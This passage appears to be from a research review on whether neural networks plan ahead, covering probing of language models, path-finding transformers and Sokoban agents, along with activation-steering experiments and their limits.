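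They first designed a task that makes pre-caching very useful. At each position, a small two-layer transformer receives a random number *x* and a switch that is on with probability *p*. If the switch is off, the correct output is *x*. If it is on, the correct output is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. The easy solution is to compute one sine at every position, store it, and add up the stored values when the switch is on. Without stored values, the network has to compute ten sines at once.

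The ordinary network learned the easy solution. A linear probe found sin(10*x*) in its first-layer activations at the position where *x* arrived, though the answer at that position does not require it. The probe could not have computed the sine from *x*, because *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear correlation. Across four values of *p*, the ordinary network's loss after scaling by *p* ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, while the myopic network's ranged from 0.97 to 1.26, little better than always answering zero (1.26). Pre-caching appeared even at *p* = 0.01, where about 90 per cent of the stored sines are never used.

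Wu and colleagues got a different result on ordinary language when they trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch in both ways. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, while a version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without learning to prepare for later tokens. A small gap shows only that a network can do well without pre-caching, so they also checked whether the ordinary model sacrificed accuracy on the present token to prepare for later ones. They trained another model to predict only the present token while reading the ordinary model's past activations. It reached a loss of 3.26, so the ordinary model sacrificed little accuracy, if any.

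Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. The models had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from having to unlearn what they learned then. Still, given this trend and the fact that even the largest model is small by current standards, it is unsafe to extend the GPT-2 result to frontier models.

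The type of task matters too. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized networks to multiply, they padded the numbers with zeros, which are easy to predict and so leave the network free to compute other things. With numbers of up to five digits padded to ten, the ordinary network multiplied 99 per cent of five-digit pairs correctly. The myopic network got 5 per cent right, down from 39 per cent without the extra zeros. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that information about later tokens faded steadily on one artificial task but stayed high on another that rewards working backwards from the end.

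Neither explanation amounts to planning as Bush and colleagues define it. A network that stores a sine for later prepares for the future without considering alternatives or evaluating consequences. Breadcrumbs don't even require preparation, since a probe can read a later token from features that the network computed only for the present one.

### Attributes of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked much further ahead in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They recorded a model's activations at the end of a prompt and trained small nonlinear probes to predict properties of the entire response it was about to write. These were its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that a story would introduce, the option chosen after an explanation, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts. They trained the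 probes on 60 per cent of the examples, chose the probe's size and layer using another 20 per cent, and tested on the remaining 20 per cent.

The probes predicted all six properties better than chance. They still worked on prompts from a different dataset, though less well, and usually worked better on larger models within a family. The models' own estimates of how long their answers would be were much less accurate than the probes'. Probes for the animal and for correctness were accurate early in the response and near the end, but less accurate in the middle.

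Dong and colleagues treat success at this kind of prediction as evidence of planning, but some of the predicted properties suggest a simpler explanation. Difficult mathematics problems usually take more steps, so if a network recognises difficulty, a probe could use that information to predict the number of steps. It could also predict mistakes, which a model presumably does not plan to make. They acknowledge that they had not determined whether the information influences what the model writes.

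Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the activations that predict a story's animal also determine it. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story, asked for a second sentence with a new animal, and trained a probe to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Dong and colleagues had used, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If the information at that token determined the animal, the story should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal did not change.

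The model might still have stored a choice of animal across several earlier tokens, which the swap did not change. But the result shows that what the probe read at the last token mostly did not determine the animal. Hanna and Ameisen also note that the text before the animal was generic. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious, so the model did not have to choose the fox in advance, and the wording is not evidence that it did.

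### Paragraphs and story events

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, adopt the definition of planning that Hanna and Ameisen reject: a model plans a paragraph if a decoder can recover information about the paragraph before the model writes it. They took activations from Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the second paragraph from them. One method copied the activations into a blank prompt and let the model continue. Another used a linear map to convert them into the format of a separate text-encoding system, which then produced a paragraph.

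As baselines, they had the model write from a blank prompt plus the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the real paragraph, and measured how similar the result was in meaning to that paragraph. A blank prompt alone scored 0.20, the five-token hint 0.50 and the model with its full context 0.82. The copying method scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55, so the activations at the break helped about as much as five tokens of the coming text. The linear map often recovered the general subject but few specifics. It did worse on outlines of whole documents, where only 24 per cent of reconstructions contained even minimal matching detail.

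Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when the next topic appears in the activations. In Gemma-2-9B, text generated from activations before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the next topic. The similarity rose to 0.48 for activations at the break and 0.65 for those after it. They conclude that the model does not plan very far ahead. The copying method may exaggerate this, because activations from the middle of a paragraph lead the model to continue that paragraph, even if they also contain information about the next one.

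Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, measured distance in story events instead of tokens. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each, and another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events. It labelled each event by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the story's world, and an event could have more than one label. At the end of each event, they used a linear probe to predict the labels of the events to come.

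In all four models, the probes predicted labels for at least the next four events better than a baseline that used only each label's frequency. Jung and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe on embeddings (numerical summaries) of the story so far, made by a separate system with no access to the models' activations. The activations gave reliably better predictions than both main text summaries only for the next event. For later events, predictions from the text could be about as good. For example, an unresolved quarrel in a story makes a later change between characters likely, whether or not the writer has planned one.

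They also tested whether the decoded information could change a story. They added the probe's direction for changes between characters to the activations of OLMo-3.1-32B throughout the writing of new stories. At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised these changes' share of the story by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered their share by 24. At the highest strength the effects were larger, but some stories became repetitive or lost all recognisable events. The intervention also affected how often the other kinds of change occurred.

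The same method failed in Gemma-4-31B, where the probes had done best, so good decoding does not guarantee control. Strong pushes in either direction reduced the number of changes between characters, and many stories broke down. The success in OLMo also does not prove that the model normally uses this direction to choose its next event, because the experimenters pushed at every token and at strengths the model might never produce itself.

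### Predictions and plans in driving networks

An agent that moves among others has to anticipate their actions as well as its own. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed three driving networks for both in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. One network learned to imitate recorded driving, another learned from reward in simulation, and the third, SMART, learned to predict the paths of several vehicles. The team divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid and trained separate linear probes to predict which squares the car and other vehicles would occupy one to four seconds later.

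The measure of what the networks had learned was the F1 score of a probe on their activations minus that of a probe on the raw input. In the imitating network, this difference for other vehicles grew until about 10,000 training scenes, then levelled off. It was larger for vehicles driving straight than for those turning or reversing. With more training, the network also got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but it did not clearly single out nearby ones that were about to come closer.

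That weakness showed up before collisions. In the imitating network, the signal for the vehicle it was about to hit concentrated near the car only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The network trained on reward showed a similar pattern, though it crashed much less often. Both networks also drove worse when the experimenters removed all other traffic, although this should have made driving easier. They seem to have used other vehicles partly as cues that had little to do with avoiding them.

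Jeon and colleagues then changed the networks' predictions to see whether the planned path would change too. They added the probe's direction for a chosen position to the activations representing another vehicle, then applied the probe for the car's own path to a later layer. Some edits made the other vehicle appear to be heading into the car's path, and others corrected a mistaken prediction. The decoded path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating network, 37 of 58 for the one trained on reward, and 40 of 64 for SMART.

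This goes further than decoding alone because it links a prediction about the world to the network's intended path. In many examples, the path also changed sensibly, by slowing down or steering away. But the measured outcome was a second probe's reading, not the car's movement. A stored rule such as "slow down when something is about to be in front" could produce the same change without the network comparing two paths.

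## Testing for routes the model did not choose

An agent that compares two routes must represent the one it rejects, if only briefly and as a single number, but an agent can forecast its own next steps without representing any alternative. A representation of an unchosen route is therefore the best signal to look for when trying to tell planning from prediction.

Finding an unchosen route in a model's internal activity does not settle whether the model is planning or predicting, because a forecast or a successor representation can include such a route too. Two studies have looked directly for unchosen routes in language models. One found information about them, and the other did not under its strictest conditions.

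### Two correct paths and a decoy

*Internal Planning in Language Models*, by Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, tests whether a network that writes one correct answer also carries information about another. The team trained small GPT-3-style transformers to find paths, with 16 million training examples for each of two path lengths. Short problems have two intermediate points per path and long ones have four. Each problem lists the connections between numbered points in random order. The start is always 1, the goal is always 2, and the other numbers change from problem to problem. In a short problem, for example, 1–9–5–2 and 1–3–7–2 both reach the goal, while the decoy 1–4–6–8 is just as long but ends elsewhere. The correct paths share only the start and the goal, and the decoy shares only the start with them.

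While reading a short problem, the network computes about 591,000 activations in the layers that the team examined. Estimates of how so many numbers depend on anything else are very unreliable, so the team compressed the activations first. They trained a second network, a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, to turn the activations into a shorter list and replace that list with the nearest of 256 stored ones. The index of the stored list is the code. A decoder rebuilds the activations from the code, and training reduces the error in the result. The autoencoder is not given the correct paths as labels, so it cannot learn to solve the problems itself, as a powerful probe might. The team compressed each short path into one of 512 codes in a similar way.

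They then measured how much the codes reveal about each other. For two codes *A* and *B*, the mutual information is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ], summed over all pairs of values *a* and *b*

Here p(a, b) is how often the two values occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. If the codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), so every logarithm is zero. Suppose each code has two equally common values. The mutual information is 1 bit if they always match, 0.53 bits if they match nine times in ten, and zero if they match half the time.

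For problems that a network solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the code for its activations and the correct path it did not write. They divided this by the mutual information between the same code and the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the activations carry more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

| Training | Short: ratio | Short: accuracy | Long: ratio | Long: accuracy |
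|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The ratio was above 1 in every case and much smaller on the harder problems. Part of the drop may come from a change of method. There are too many possible long paths to compress in the same way, so for these the team averaged the information about each intermediate point, measured separately.

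Multi-token training had no consistent effect on the ratio, although it adds a second output that must predict the token after next, which might encourage a network to prepare for later steps. The network trained only on the next token had the higher ratio on short problems but the lower ratio on long ones. In both cases, the network with the higher ratio was also more accurate, so the ratio may depend more on how well a network has learned the task than on how it was trained.

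Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons within one setting, not as a direct measure of planning. They note that it describes averages over many problems, so it does not show how a network processes any one prompt. But they call the networks "branch-aware", a term they introduce by describing planners that keep track of several possible futures and compare them. The ratios are evidence that information about both correct paths is present, but not that the network compares the paths.

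A pure forecaster could produce the same result. Either correct path counted as the right answer in training, so the best forecast gives both a substantial probability and the decoy almost none. A simpler process would also raise the ratio. Only the correct paths touch point 2, so a network that marked the numbers listed next to 2 would mark half of the intermediate points on each correct path and none of the decoy's.

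*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes another way a network can represent rejected routes without weighing them one by one. The team trained small transformers to name the next step towards a goal in a graph, then reconstructed the computation by disturbing activations and the connections between tokens. For each point in the graph, the network stored the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, so if point 3 was reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, the next layer added 5 to the set for 1. A network can use such sets to choose a step by checking which neighbour's set contains the goal. The paper calls this search, but the network does not have to write out a route or rank one against another. The sets are more like a successor representation that the network builds from each prompt, and they include the rejected branches as a by-product.

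Forecasts of ordinary text can also include alternatives. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2 3B reason through multiple-choice mathematics problems. At each token, they sampled many continuations to estimate how likely the model was to reach each answer. A linear probe on Llama's activations predicted these probabilities with an error of 0.11, where zero is perfect. A probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, given the same text, had an error of 0.19, and always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Llama's activations therefore seem to hold some information about its possible answers that is not readily available from the text. However, the study used only ten problems, and part of the gap could reflect differences in how well the two models represent text. A forecaster would also have probabilities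 like those the probe recovered.

### Looking for an abandoned branch

Sion looked for a route that the model should reject. Each prompt describes a small graph as a list of rules, with rewards at the ends. Two actions, A and B, lead to separate branches, and the model must reply with the letter of the better one. In the main test, each branch has three intermediate states. A separate program computes the correct answer and the states on both branches.

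The probe's original target was the end of the unchosen branch. In all 300 pilot graphs, this end had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a decoder could find it by comparing a few numbers. Sion changed the target to the second state on that branch, which the probe had to pick out from the six intermediate states.

The test would mean little if the model could not do the task, so models had to score at least 70 per cent in screening. Qwen3-4B chose correctly on only 9 of 16 two-step graphs, and Qwen3-32B (61 per cent) and OLMo-3.1-32B (55 per cent) also fell short. Gemma-4-31B answered all 40 screening questions correctly, then all 60 in a second check and 48 of 60 on four-step graphs.

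Sion took Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer, *z*, and scored each candidate state *c* with the formula

s(c) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c)

The vector e(c) is the embedding of the state's label, the numbers the model assigns to it before reading any context. Training adjusts the matrices U and V so that the correct state gets the highest score. The test used pairs of graphs that differed in the unchosen branch but had the same best action, and the probe had to name the right state in both. Guessing would succeed on about 1 pair in 36 (0.028).

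Sion fixed the method and the criterion for success in advance and used the final test data only once. On 293 pairs, the probe's accuracy was 0.020. A decoder that saw only seven features of the text and the model's choice, and did not try to trace a path, reached 0.195. To succeed, the probe had to beat four baselines, but it beat only one, which had scored zero.

This result is almost no evidence about whether Gemma represents the unchosen route, because the same kind of probe also failed to identify the first state on the chosen branch, which is written in the prompt. Simple linear probes on the same model could decode its choice (97 to 100 per cent accuracy) and the difference between the rewards (about 93 per cent). The activations therefore contained this information, but the original probe could not connect activations to arbitrary labels.

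### Reconstruction by elimination

Sion next replaced the fixed embeddings with the activations that Gemma computes when it reads each label in the rules. These activations carry context, such as where a state lies in the graph. Accuracy for the unchosen state rose to as high as 0.82 on single graphs and about 0.69 on pairs.

This evidence for an unchosen route is weaker than it looked, because the task has only two states at the second step, one on each branch. A decoder that detects the state on the chosen branch can therefore identify the other by elimination. Sion built a decoder that did this, and it scored 0.818 on pairs, against 0.688 for the probe that decoded the unchosen state directly. In the small maze, a decoder could likewise detect that the agent is heading for the right-hand halfway square and output the left-hand one as the alternative. It would be correct every time, even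 if the agent's activations contained nothing about the left corridor.

More data or a better probe would not solve this problem, because the correct answer can be worked out from the model's choice and the list of candidates. The decoy in the path-finding study gives some protection. Knowing which path the network wrote rules out that path's points for both the unused correct path and the decoy, so elimination alone should not favour either.

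### Two worlds with different abandoned routes

To prevent elimination, Sion gave the unchosen branch a fork of its own. For example, the left corridor in the maze might split into two squares, X and Y. In one version, X leads to the reward of 6 and Y to a dead end. In the other, the two are swapped. The agent turns right for the reward of 10 in both, so neither its choice nor the list of squares reveals which version it is in. Sion made the dead ends as long as the rewarded routes because, in earlier drafts, how often each label appeared gave away the answer.

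The order of the rules also matters, because a language model computes the activations at each token only from that token and earlier ones. In the strictest condition, the rules that differ come after the places where the model reads X and Y, so the activations at X and Y must be the same in both worlds. Sion confirmed in 1,000 pairs that they were bit-for-bit identical.

A short proof shows what this achieves. Call the two worlds W and W′, and suppose they are equally common. A decoder receives the agent's choice, the list of candidates, and the activations at X and Y, all of which are the same in W and W′. It answers X with probability *q* and Y with probability *r*, where *q* + *r* is at most 1. These probabilities must also be the same in both worlds, because the decoder has no input that differs. Since X is correct in W and Y is correct in W′,

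accuracy = ½*q* + ½*r* ≤ ½

A decoder that always gives the same answer to the same input is right in one world and wrong in the other. Guessing at random does no better if the guesses don't depend on which world the decoder is in. The same limit applies to the average over many pairs of worlds, and to any decoder that works by elimination from these inputs.

A decoder can score reliably above 0.5 only if its input differs between the worlds. Sion's probe used such an input, the activation just before the answer, which Gemma computes after reading the altered rules. A score reliably above 0.5 would have shown that this activation contributes information about the unchosen branch, but not that Gemma simulated the branch. The model could instead have worked backwards from the reward or formed a general summary of the rules.

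Sion also had to correct the chance level. The original plan was to count a pair as a success if both answers were right, assuming that a guessing decoder would succeed on a quarter of pairs. But a decoder might always give different answers for the two worlds and assign them at random, in which case it would get both right on half the pairs. In simulations, the planned rule falsely detected a signal in this pattern every time. Sion therefore scored each world separately against 0.5 and used families of related graphs as the units of the statistical test.

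In the first run, the probe's accuracy on the unchosen branch was 0.479, but the probe had failed a sensitivity check. It identified the first state on the chosen branch in only 40 per cent of cases, and Sion required 80. With more training data and a layer selected for this simpler task, it reached 89 per cent. It also identified which of two continuations on the chosen branch led to the reward, with an accuracy of 0.756. On the unchosen branch, its accuracy was still only 0.521 (p = 0.18, 141 families), which is not clearly better than chance.

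Accuracy rose to 0.703 when the altered rules came before X and Y in the prompt, which allowed the activations at those labels to vary between the worlds. Decoders that used the label activations without the activation before the answer did no better than chance, so the signal seemed to depend on the combination. Sion made this comparison after seeing the results and did not confirm it on new data.

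Another late analysis suggested that the chosen route might be easier for the probe to identify than the rejected one. In 26 families where the activations at the labels happened to be identical, the probe identified the chosen continuation with 0.712 accuracy. Sion selected this small group afterwards, and the graphs differed in other ways from those used for the unchosen branch.

### Whether the two studies conflict

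The two studies reached different results, but they tested different things. In the path-finding task, the unused path was an equally good answer that the network might well have written. In Sion's task, it was a worse option. Gemma could have rejected it by comparing the two rewards, 5.4 and 9, without representing whether the route on the left ran through X or Y. The failure to decode X or Y is therefore compatible with a comparison of values. Sion's probes could decode the difference between the two rewards, but the prompt gives both numbers, so this does not prove that Gemma compared them.

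The studies also measured activations in different places. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues summarised activations from the whole prompt, including those at the tokens that name the points on each path. In the strictest test, Sion checked whether a single activation before the answer added anything to label activations that could not distinguish the worlds. Sion also found a signal when those label activations could change. A network might keep information about rejected routes at the tokens that describe them and never copy it to where it produces its answer.

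Their training also differed. The path-finding networks were trained on millions of examples of one task, while Gemma is a general model that was given the rules in a prompt. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that training can make such a difference in models that reason through activations instead of words. Models trained from scratch on a graph task showed signs of representing several possible next steps at once, while models trained first on ordinary language and then on the task learned shortcuts instead.

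The measures are also hard to compare. A ratio of 7.6 could mean 0.76 bits against 0.1, or 0.0076 against 0.001, and in either case a probe could still perform barely above chance on individual cases. Sion's interval for the unchosen branch runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so the test may have missed a small effect. If the true accuracy were about 0.52, a further test on 600 families would have had only a 35 per cent chance of detecting it.

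The failures of Sion's two probes therefore deserve different weight. The first probe could not read even labels printed in the prompt, so its failure rules out nothing of interest about the model. The second had passed checks on similar information about the chosen branch, so its failure is evidence that the final activation at the tested layer does not represent the unchosen continuation as accessibly as the chosen one. It does not rule out a representation at another token or layer, or in a form that this type of probe cannot read. It also does not apply to the graphs on which Gemma chose wrongly, about 27 per cent of the total, because Sion left them out.

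### Four contrasts

Sion proposes four experimental contrasts for research on unchosen routes.

| Contrast | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Changes the unchosen route while keeping the choice and as much else as possible the same | The signal follows the unchosen route under those conditions |
| Resistance to reconstruction | Compares the probe with decoders that see only the prompt, the choice or the candidates, and with others of equal capacity | Those simpler decoders do not explain the signal |
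| Prospective computation | Makes the search harder and measures how the activations change, with controls for irrelevant differences | The changes are compatible with a particular process |
| Causal intervention | Alters the representation of a possible future and checks for the predicted effect | That representation contributes to the choice, if the alteration was selective |

Sion's experiments cover only the first two. Research on "latent reasoning" shows why the others matter. Coconut, a method for training language models to reason without words, feeds a model's last activations back in as its next input. When earlier researchers translated these activations into words, they found several candidate next steps at first, then a growing preference for those leading to the answer. They interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores every route one step at a time.

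Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a control model in the same stages but gave it fixed, learned tokens in place of the fed-back activations. The control showed the same pattern, so the pattern did not depend on the feedback that supposedly carried out the search. They then removed Coconut's latent steps. Its accuracy on graph problems fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, but its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent, so removing the steps could have a large effect where the model relied on them.

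Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found a likely reason for the graph result. In their version of the same kind of model, the final answer was already dominant at the first latent step, which suggests that the model had computed it while processing the question. By contrast, a small two-layer network trained from scratch on a simplified task depended on the latent steps. Its accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent without them.

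That dependence, together with the signs of several possible next steps in its activations, makes the small network more likely to be searching than the fine-tuned models. But removing every latent step also removes the chosen route and anything else the network has stored in those steps. To test whether the rejected options affect the network's choice, a researcher would have to strengthen or weaken one of them and check whether the choice changes in the expected direction.

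## Probing and redirecting the plans of a Sokoban agent

Two teams have decoded planned routes from the activations of networks that play Sokoban, then edited the activations to make the networks take different routes.

### Why one push can lose the game

In the version of Sokoban that Bush and colleagues used, the agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid containing walls, four boxes and four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there for good.

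A push can also ruin a level without trapping the box. Suppose one target lies at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the entrance target earns a reward at once, but it blocks the corridor, so the agent can no longer reach the second box. To avoid this mistake, the agent must consider what it will need to do many moves later.

The agent learned only from rewards. It gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Its design included no rules for how boxes move. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

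The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and these carry over from one move to the next. The network runs for three ticks before choosing each move. On each tick, each layer updates every square's numbers using those of the neighbouring squares and a summary of the whole board. The top layer's output then feeds back into the bottom layer.

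### Reading a plan from single squares

Because the network has a place for every square, Bush and colleagues guessed that it would also plan square by square. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They took the correct labels from what the agent did in the rest of the level.

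Most squares have the label "never", so the team gave the five labels equal weight when averaging their F1 scores. These are the averages for the third layer, next to those of probes given only the board.

| What the probe predicts | Network, one square | Board, one square | Network, 3 × 3 squares | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
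| Next push of a box off the square | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Access to the neighbouring squares improved the board probes a lot but the network probes only a little. The network therefore seems to store most of its information about a square's future at that square's own position in the grid.

The one-square board probe is a weak baseline, because knowing that a square is empty gives almost no information about what will happen there. The 3 × 3 probe is a fairer comparison, but even it cannot trace a route around distant walls. The scores show that the network has computed a good deal about its own future behaviour, but not how it did so, since an agent that only forecast its habits could produce the same scores.

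Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained larger probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes trained on the board itself. The plan appears instead to be a map of arrows. Following the arrows gives a sequence of actions, although where two paths cross, the map may not show which one the agent will take first.

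### How the plan takes shape

To see how a plan forms, Bush and colleagues applied the box probe at successive ticks or moves and drew its predictions as arrows on the board. In simple levels designed for this, chains of arrows grew from boxes towards targets and from targets back towards boxes until they met. Several chains could grow during the same tick. They compare this to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once and can be faster because the two searches meet in the middle.

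Some of the early routes would have failed. In one level, the arrows first led from a box through a corridor to the nearest target, a route that would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the following ticks, they changed to a longer route. In another level, the arrows led from two boxes to the same target, which was the only one that one of the boxes could reach. By the fifth tick, the arrows for the other box led to a different target.

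The team also changed levels during play. When a new wall blocked the decoded route, the arrows moved to a route around it in all five published examples. When a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, the arrows moved to the shortcut in three of five examples.

Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over these ticks in all three layers. These scores measure how well the arrows match what the agent later did, so the rise shows that the decoded route came closer to the final one. That would happen if the network replaced bad routes with better ones, but also if it simply completed an unfinished forecast.

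As a more specific test, Bush and colleagues built 80 corridor puzzle levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. With the shortest corridors, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. It needed two extra steps to solve that many when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14.

In the illustrated examples, a path extended backward from the box at the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the planned first push changed, and the agent moved the nearest box out of the way. Backward search would produce this pattern, but so would any process in which information about the far box has to pass from square to square before it can affect the first push.

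### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues next tried to change the agent's plan. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 25 in which it could push a box to a target by a short route or a long one. They rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each type. The agent took the shorter option when they did not intervene.

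At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at the squares along the short route. They also added a vector for a direction at one square, to start the agent or the box along the long route, until that move had happened. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

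| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors had widely varying effects on the agent's path. In layer 3, the standard deviation across five sets of vectors was 37.9 percentage points, so some sets must have worked fairly often. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent leave it. The comparison is clearer for box routes in layer 3, where random vectors rarely worked.

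These results are good evidence that the agent uses the arrows to choose its moves. The researchers specified only one square of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest. In the published examples, the plan decoded four steps later had changed to match. Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success, much more for the agent's paths than for box routes.

In another experiment, Bush and colleagues tried to improve the agent's play on 200 corridor levels that it always failed without extra time but mostly solved with it. They added a vector at the corridor entrance to represent the agent stepping in, as it would have to do later. This edit did not specify where the box should go, but in layer 2 it was highly successful at making the agent push the box aside and solve the level.

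Adding vectors that directly represent moving the box aside worked no better than adding random vectors in layer 2, but it worked well in layer 3. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned moves in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. The experiment is useful because changing a later step in the plan also changed an earlier push that was incompatible with it.

### A harder test of cause and effect

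Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC for about eight times as long and tested it on a standard set of hard levels, which an agent cannot solve by always taking the nearest reward. Their box probe predicted over 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to an ordinary training level takes only 30 steps, so on longer levels the network represents pushes far ahead.

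They also edited the activations more precisely. Bush and colleagues added a fixed vector, whatever the activations already contained. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level, α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here *h* is the list of activations at a square, *p* is the probe's vector for the chosen direction, and *h* · *p* is the current score. If α is 30 and the score is 12, the edit raises the score by 18. If the score is above 30, the edit leaves it unchanged. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero, then checked whether the agent's behaviour changed as intended.

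| Property | Probe's F1 score (%) | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's next step | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The averages come from 24,000 data points. For the best case, the team tried all three alternative directions at a square and counted a success if any of them worked without getting a box stuck in an obvious way. A best of three is bound to exceed an average, but the team measured it because edits to box directions seemed to work only when the new push did not get the box stuck in this way.

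The table also shows that probe accuracy doesn't reliably predict the effect of an edit. The next box is easier to decode than the agent's direction, but editing the representation of the next box had less effect.

The 7.1 per cent for the agent's direction is far below the 98.8 per cent in Bush and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments tested different interventions. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route, at every step, in levels where a second route was available. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square at a time in hard levels, where most alternative steps make little sense. They found that the agent followed edits to its own path when it had two equally good paths, and that box directions guided it more effectively when many paths were open. This suggests that the network determines where the boxes should go and fits the agent's movements around that.

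When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one. In a nearly empty level, the agent followed four edited pushes and then switched to a shorter route. The researchers suggest this happened because they had edited only the current square, so activations elsewhere still contained information that contradicted the edit. This explanation is simpler than another possibility, that the network evaluates its plan and rejects it.

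### Pacing before the first push

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent sometimes walks in circles, which lowers its score and achieves nothing on the board. The team found 13,702 of these cycles in a set of medium-difficulty levels, and most began in the first five steps. They argue that training favoured the habit because it gives the network time to improve its plan before it makes a push it cannot undo.

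If so, pacing should begin when the plan is poor. The team compared steps at which a cycle began with steps equally far into other episodes. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51 per cent at the start of a cycle and 68 per cent at the matching steps. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. The decoded plan also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

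A plan might improve faster only because it was poor and had more room to improve. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore retrained the network with the option to stand still, and varied the penalty for doing so. As the penalty shrank, the agent stood still more often, but the total number of steps it spent pacing or waiting stayed roughly constant. They also forced the original agent to wait in place of each cycle, for the same number of steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps.

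These experiments make it hard to dismiss most of the pacing as aimless, but the network could produce these results without representing that it is stalling. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31 per cent, against 12.8 per cent for always answering yes. Training could have produced the habit just by making pushes less likely while the plan is incomplete.

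Bush and colleagues tested whether their network's plans were linked to its benefit from extra time over the course of training. They saved a copy of the network after every million training steps, up to 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode its plan and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when given a pause of five extra steps. The two measures were strongly correlated. Copies whose decoded plans improved more during the pause also solved more additional levels.

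One would expect this if the agent used the extra time to plan. However, the correlation is weaker evidence than the steering experiments because all the copies come from one training run. Many abilities improve together during training, and two can do so without either depending on the other.

### The evidence for evaluation

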